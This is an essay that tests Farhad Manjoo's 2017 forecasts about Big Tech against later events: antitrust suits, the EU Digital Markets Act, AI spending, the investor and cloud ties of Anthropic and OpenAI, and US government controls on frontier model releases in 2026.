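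A week later, in *But what should we actually do about Facebook?* (2021), Manjoo considered six options. Manjoo favored "strong privacy and transparency rules", including limits on the personal data that advertising companies collect and a requirement to open platform data to outside researchers. Rules on what Facebook may publish were the "least palatable" choice. Manjoo thought breaking up the company would correct the mistake of letting it buy its rivals and immediately reduce the power of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. But Manjoo doubted the courts would allow a breakup, and agreed with an advocate of breakups that it would not be enough by itself. Manjoo expected politicians to disagree about what was wrong with Facebook and do nothing.

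The blog Calm Down Ben replied that privacy rules would please the small share of users who worry about privacy but would not address what most users dislike. It argued that targeted advertising had played only a minor part in spreading misinformation in 2016, and that ordinary sharing had done far more. This is a fair objection to privacy law as a cure for false news, but a weaker one to Manjoo's wider complaint that Facebook held too much information about everyone.

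### What governments did after 2017

If Manjoo's forecast meant that Washington would leave the Five alone, it was wrong within about three years. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook that December. Suits against Amazon and Apple followed. The first two suits came under President Trump, although The Nation (2026) presents the litigation as the Biden administration's campaign. The magazine reported in May 2026 that Trump's second administration had continued every major case but described them as a defense of conservative speech.

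| Target | Claim | Ruling or remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search (sued 2020) | It paid to be the default search engine and so shut out rivals | Illegal monopoly (August 2024); limits on contracts and some data sharing, but no breakup (September 2025) | Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| Google, advertising technology (sued 2023) | It monopolized the tools that websites use to sell advertising | Illegal monopolies in two markets (April 2025) | The Justice Department asked the judge to order the sale of Google's ad exchange |
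| Meta (sued 2020) | It bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors | Meta won (November 2025) | The FTC appealed in January 2026 |
| Amazon (sued 2023) | It stops merchants from offering lower prices elsewhere and overcharges them | No ruling on the monopoly claim before trial | The judge set a trial for February 2027 |
| Apple (sued 2024) | It restricts apps and devices that would make it easier to leave the iPhone | The judge refused to dismiss the case (June 2025) | The case moved toward trial |
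| EU Digital Markets Act (obligations from March 2024) | The largest platforms must not favor their own services or trap business users | Fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta (April 2025) | Both companies challenged the fines in court |

The Google search case is the clearest evidence against Manjoo's reasons for pessimism. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken the law even though search is free and people like it. Google had paid Apple and others more than $26 billion in 2021 for default placement. It could also raise the price of search advertisements without worrying about competitors, so the harm was in prices after all, but in those paid by advertisers.

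Mehta was much more cautious about the remedy. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data, but he let it keep the Chrome browser and go on paying for default placement. One of his reasons was that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

The obstacle Manjoo had described decided the Meta case. In June 2021, a judge threw out the FTC's first complaint for failing to show that Facebook was a monopoly. The agency revised it and went to trial, arguing that Meta dominated a market for keeping up with friends and family in which Snapchat was its main rival. Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that it had no monopoly in a market that included them. TikTok had barely reached the United States when Manjoo wrote, so the ruling also gives some support to people who expected newcomers to keep the Five in check.

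The Amazon case will be an unexpected test of Khan's argument, because the FTC's complaint relies heavily on prices and a court could accept it under the standard she had criticized. Khan, who became chair of the FTC in 2021, told WNYC Studios' *Will the Government Put the Reins on Amazon?* that Amazon was a gatekeeper between millions of shoppers and the merchants who depended on it. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Competition law & digital technology companies*, the FTC alleges that Amazon keeps sellers and rivals from lowering prices and also makes the service worse for shoppers.

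By the end of 2025, no judge in these cases had ordered a company to sell any of its businesses, so Manjoo's forecast was still right if "stop" meant breaking the companies up. Manjoo was right about Congress too. A bill to keep the largest platforms from favoring their own products passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 16 to 6 in January 2022, according to Brookings, but never became law. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp wrote that it "died a quiet death" before its sponsors proposed a new version. He also opposes the new version, because it singles out a few successful companies without the usual evidence of harm to competition.

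The European Union did pass such a law, the Digital Markets Act. In September 2023, the European Commission named six companies as "gatekeepers" under the act, Manjoo's five and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Commission does not have to prove that a gatekeeper has a monopoly or has raised prices, which removes two of the difficulties Manjoo saw in American law. Apple had to let people in the EU install apps from other stores on their iPhones, which it had refused to do since opening its own store in 2008. The penalties have been small so far. The Commission may fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, and Apple's fine of €500 million was about 0.15%.

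## The May 2017 column on AI, and who controls frontier AI now

In *Google, Not the Government, Is Building the Future* (May 17, 2017), Manjoo argued that whoever pays for research into artificial intelligence gets to decide how people use it. Unless the US government spent far more, Manjoo wrote, "it is the corporations that will decide". The companies were still inventing this technology, while antitrust law deals mostly with markets that a company already dominates.

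### The case for public money

Manjoo wrote the column during Google's yearly conference for software developers but saw little there that was groundbreaking. One new feature let people identify a flower by pointing a phone at it. Manjoo was more interested in Google's long-term research, which aimed to teach computers to understand language, diagnose diseases and even make art. Manjoo disagreed with critics who liked to say that Silicon Valley no longer worked on anything important, though a start-up selling a $700 juicer had just given those critics a new example. In Manjoo's view, technology companies were paying for the biggest projects of all, while the federal government was becoming less willing to do so.

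The Five were on track to spend more than $60 billion on research and development in 2017. The federal government spent about $67 billion on all nondefense research in 2015. A White House report from the last weeks of the Obama administration found that only $1.1 billion went to unclassified AI research in 2015, and recommended spending several times as much.

The first two figures cover research of every kind, including the companies' work on new iPhones and the government's work on medicine. They show that the five companies had nearly caught up with the government's civilian research budget. Only the $1.1 billion figure measures spending on AI, and Manjoo had no company total to compare it with.

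According to the White House report, more federal money would let researchers work on basic questions with no immediate use, and would give the government a say in the technology by letting it choose which projects to fund. Manjoo granted that the companies were behaving rather like universities at the time, publishing their findings and renting out some of their AI tools.

Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, was less reassured. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research group, and Brockman told Manjoo that he and others had started it partly because private companies were on course to build the first powerful AI systems. If only for-profit companies developed AI, he warned, they would probably use it "to benefit just one organization and group of people". He contrasted this with the internet, which was open to everyone because the government had paid for it, whereas a single company might have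 produced something more like the telephone network.

The internet is an awkward example, because the Five built their platforms on it. Public money helped keep the network open, but it didn't stop a few companies from controlling search, advertising and app stores. Manjoo should also have hesitated because Alphabet's Eric Schmidt had just called for more federal research funding in The Washington Post, so he evidently did not see it as a threat to the company.

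### Objections from the left and the right

Keith Spencer made a similar objection in Salon's *What The New York Times gets wrong about Silicon Valley*. Spencer thought public research was a great idea but that the government could do more. For example, it could break up Google, turn Facebook and Twitter into regulated monopolies or worker-owned companies, or make companies pay the public a royalty on any product that used publicly funded science.

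The royalty is the most relevant of these proposals because it attaches a condition to the money. Without such a condition, Google can use a published discovery as freely as anyone else, and it has more computers to use it with. Breaking up Google or changing who owns Facebook would reduce their existing power but not determine who pays for the next round of research.

Glickman, Kak and Myers West have since made a related argument about the AI industry, warning that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. They are criticizing government support for the big AI companies' data centers, which is quite different from the research funding Manjoo wanted. But Manjoo's phrase "chip in" could describe either policy, and money for the data centers could strengthen the companies that worried Manjoo.

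John Tamny saw nothing to worry about, arguing in RealClearMarkets' *Google Is Building the Future, and the New York Times Is Depressed* that companies innovate better than governments because failure costs companies money, while governments keep collecting taxes however badly their projects go. In his view, federal agencies had produced only primitive versions of the internet and satellite navigation, and private companies had made them useful.

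One of Tamny's examples now looks weak. He praised Amazon for using hits like its Echo speaker to pay for failed experiments, but ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* reports that the division that makes the Echo lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon sold the speakers at or below cost, hoping people would shop by voice, but they mostly didn't. A company with large enough profits elsewhere can ignore failure for years, much as Tamny said governments do. He also didn't answer Manjoo's main question, because even if companies are better at building AI, someone still has to decide what it may be used for.

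### Research budgets and data centers since 2017

The gap that worried Manjoo has grown. By ITIF's count, the Five spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, nearly four times the 2017 figure. They spent slightly less than the government's nondefense research budget in 2017, but they now spend well over the entire federal research budget, including defense, which ITIF put at $172 billion. Amazon's accounts mix research with the cost of running its websites and other infrastructure, which inflates the Five's total in both years.

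Research budgets also leave out much of what frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now requires. Developers train and run these models in data centers full of specialized chips, which companies record as capital spending, separately from research. The Five's capital spending was more than $250 billion in 2024. For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That is as much as $740 billion for four companies, almost three times what all five spent in 2024. Some of it pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

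### Who builds the leading models

Manjoo made two more specific forecasts about AI in other columns that year. In January 2017, Manjoo wrote that the battles over AI and most other promising technologies "are being waged among the Five", and in October predicted that one or more of the companies would own AI. No one has published a test of these forecasts against the AI industry of late 2026, so the comparison here is new. It depends partly on what "owning" AI means, which Manjoo did not explain.

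The January forecast was wrong about the models themselves. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google, with Gemini 4, is the only one of the Five that competes with them at the top. Anthropic did not exist in 2017, but OpenAI did, and Manjoo interviewed one of its founders four months after writing that the contest was among the Five.

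Other companies outside the Five matter too. Nvidia supplies most of the chips. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center according to a November 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind the leaders, but they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't recall those copies or control how people use them, which makes it hard for any company to own AI as a whole. DeepSeek told the news site TechNode in December 2026 that chips from Huawei, another Chinese company, were handling substantial traffic for one of its models, so at least part of its service needs neither Nvidia nor the Five.

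The evidence for Manjoo's view is that Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from members of the Five, which also own large parts of both companies.

### How Amazon's deal with Anthropic works

Amazon began by buying a stake in Anthropic, investing $8 billion before April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest another $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more in the future. By Anthropic's public offering in November, Amazon had put in about $18 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of Amazon's later payments depend on computing capacity milestones.

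Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. If it uses less, it has to pay the difference. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, added that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. The minimum averages $11 billion a year and totals about six times what Amazon has invested, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

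Anthropic uses Amazon's chips to train its Claude models and run them for customers. The agreement gives Anthropic up to five gigawatts of capacity, much of it on Trainium, a chip that Amazon designed. Anthropic's use of Trainium reduces the number of chips that Amazon has to buy from Nvidia.

Amazon then sells access to Claude to its own cloud customers. It bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft do the same, and sales through the three companies' clouds brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That share is up from 11% in 2023 but down slightly since 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

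Finally, Amazon gains when Anthropic's value rises. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the price of the public offering. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Amazon sells its own AI models, called Nova, but it also makes money if customers choose Claude instead. Manjoo described much the same arrangement between the Five and start-ups in October 2017, although Anthropic is now far larger than any start-up Manjoo had in mind.

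Google has a similar position, with a 13.4% stake and at least $121.3 billion in promised spending from Anthropic. Anthropic has also committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, which Sean calculated is only about 31% of the computing and infrastructure Anthropic has signed for. Most of its commitments are to other suppliers, so it does not depend only on the Five.

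### What a stake does and doesn't buy

Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic give them a claim on profits but, unlike most shares, no vote on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes who has those votes.

| | Share of Anthropic's stock | Minimum payments from Anthropic for computing | Say in choosing the seven directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | None |
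| Google | 13.4% | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | None |
| Company held by Anthropic's seven founders | One special share with no claim on profits | None | Majority of the vote for three |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None needed for its board rights | None | Elects four |

The trust is a separate body whose trustees choose their own successors. The founders and trustees together, rather than the investors who supplied most of the money, decide who runs the company that sets Claude's rules.

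Suppliers can have influence without votes. Anthropic's prospectus warned that cloud providers might put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. The providers can also see some of Anthropic's prices. A company that delivered chips late could slow Claude down without any say in what Claude is allowed to do. Zinner noted that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

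FTC staff had earlier examined such influence in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, some rights to be consulted and some exclusive terms. The AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that the partnerships would make it hard for these developers to change suppliers, give the cloud companies sensitive information and leave other developers short of chips and engineers. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

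Both developers have since found more suppliers, which eases the first worry, but the conflicts of interest remain. Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft in its prospectus as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, all at once. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry when she led the commission, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned regulators.

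Manjoo's October forecast was largely right about Amazon, Google and Microsoft if owning AI means collecting rent and a share of the profits. But if owning AI means deciding what the best models may do, the forecast was right only about Google, which decides that for Gemini.

### The company that was meant to be different

OpenAI's structure has changed since Brockman described it to Manjoo. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26%. Those percentages date from the restructuring, and any new shares issued since then would have reduced them. Only the foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard (2026) explained in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*

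Microsoft also supplies OpenAI with computing. When OpenAI restructured, the two companies announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Like Amazon with Anthropic, Microsoft has a large claim on OpenAI's profits and a large cloud order from the company, but it does not choose OpenAI's directors.

Brockman had complained that private companies lacked a built-in way to make sure everyone benefited from AI. The foundation is supposed to provide one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported the value of its holdings at the end of 2025 and put its grants for that year at about $41 million, roughly 0.02% of the holdings. One year is too short to judge a charity whose wealth is mostly shares in one company. But so far the foundation has become very rich from OpenAI's success and has given the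 public little of the money.

*Already, ChatGPT Is Changing How I Do My Job*, Manjoo's 2023 New York Times column, is about how a writer can use the chatbot for tasks such as finding the right word. It is not about corporate power, and it does not revisit the 2017 argument in light of OpenAI's rise.

### What the government can stop

The May 2017 column assumed that the government would gain influence over AI mainly by paying for it. But on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, the laws that restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic could not offer the models again until July 1.

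OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. That same month, an executive order had called for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

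This is the strongest evidence against Manjoo's claim that corporations would decide how to use AI unless the government paid for more of the research. Washington took two of the leading models off the market for almost three weeks, and it did not need to have funded them to do so. Amazon and Google had put about $51 billion into Anthropic by November, counting Google's purchase alongside the public offering, but their shares gave them no comparable power. Control of AI has depended much less on funding than Manjoo expected.

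But stopping a release is a narrower power than Manjoo wanted the government to have. An export order can't make a company study a neglected disease or share its profits. When the government doesn't step in, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still decide what their models will do, who may use them and how much to charge. The public also knows little about how officials use their new influence. In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the testing system.
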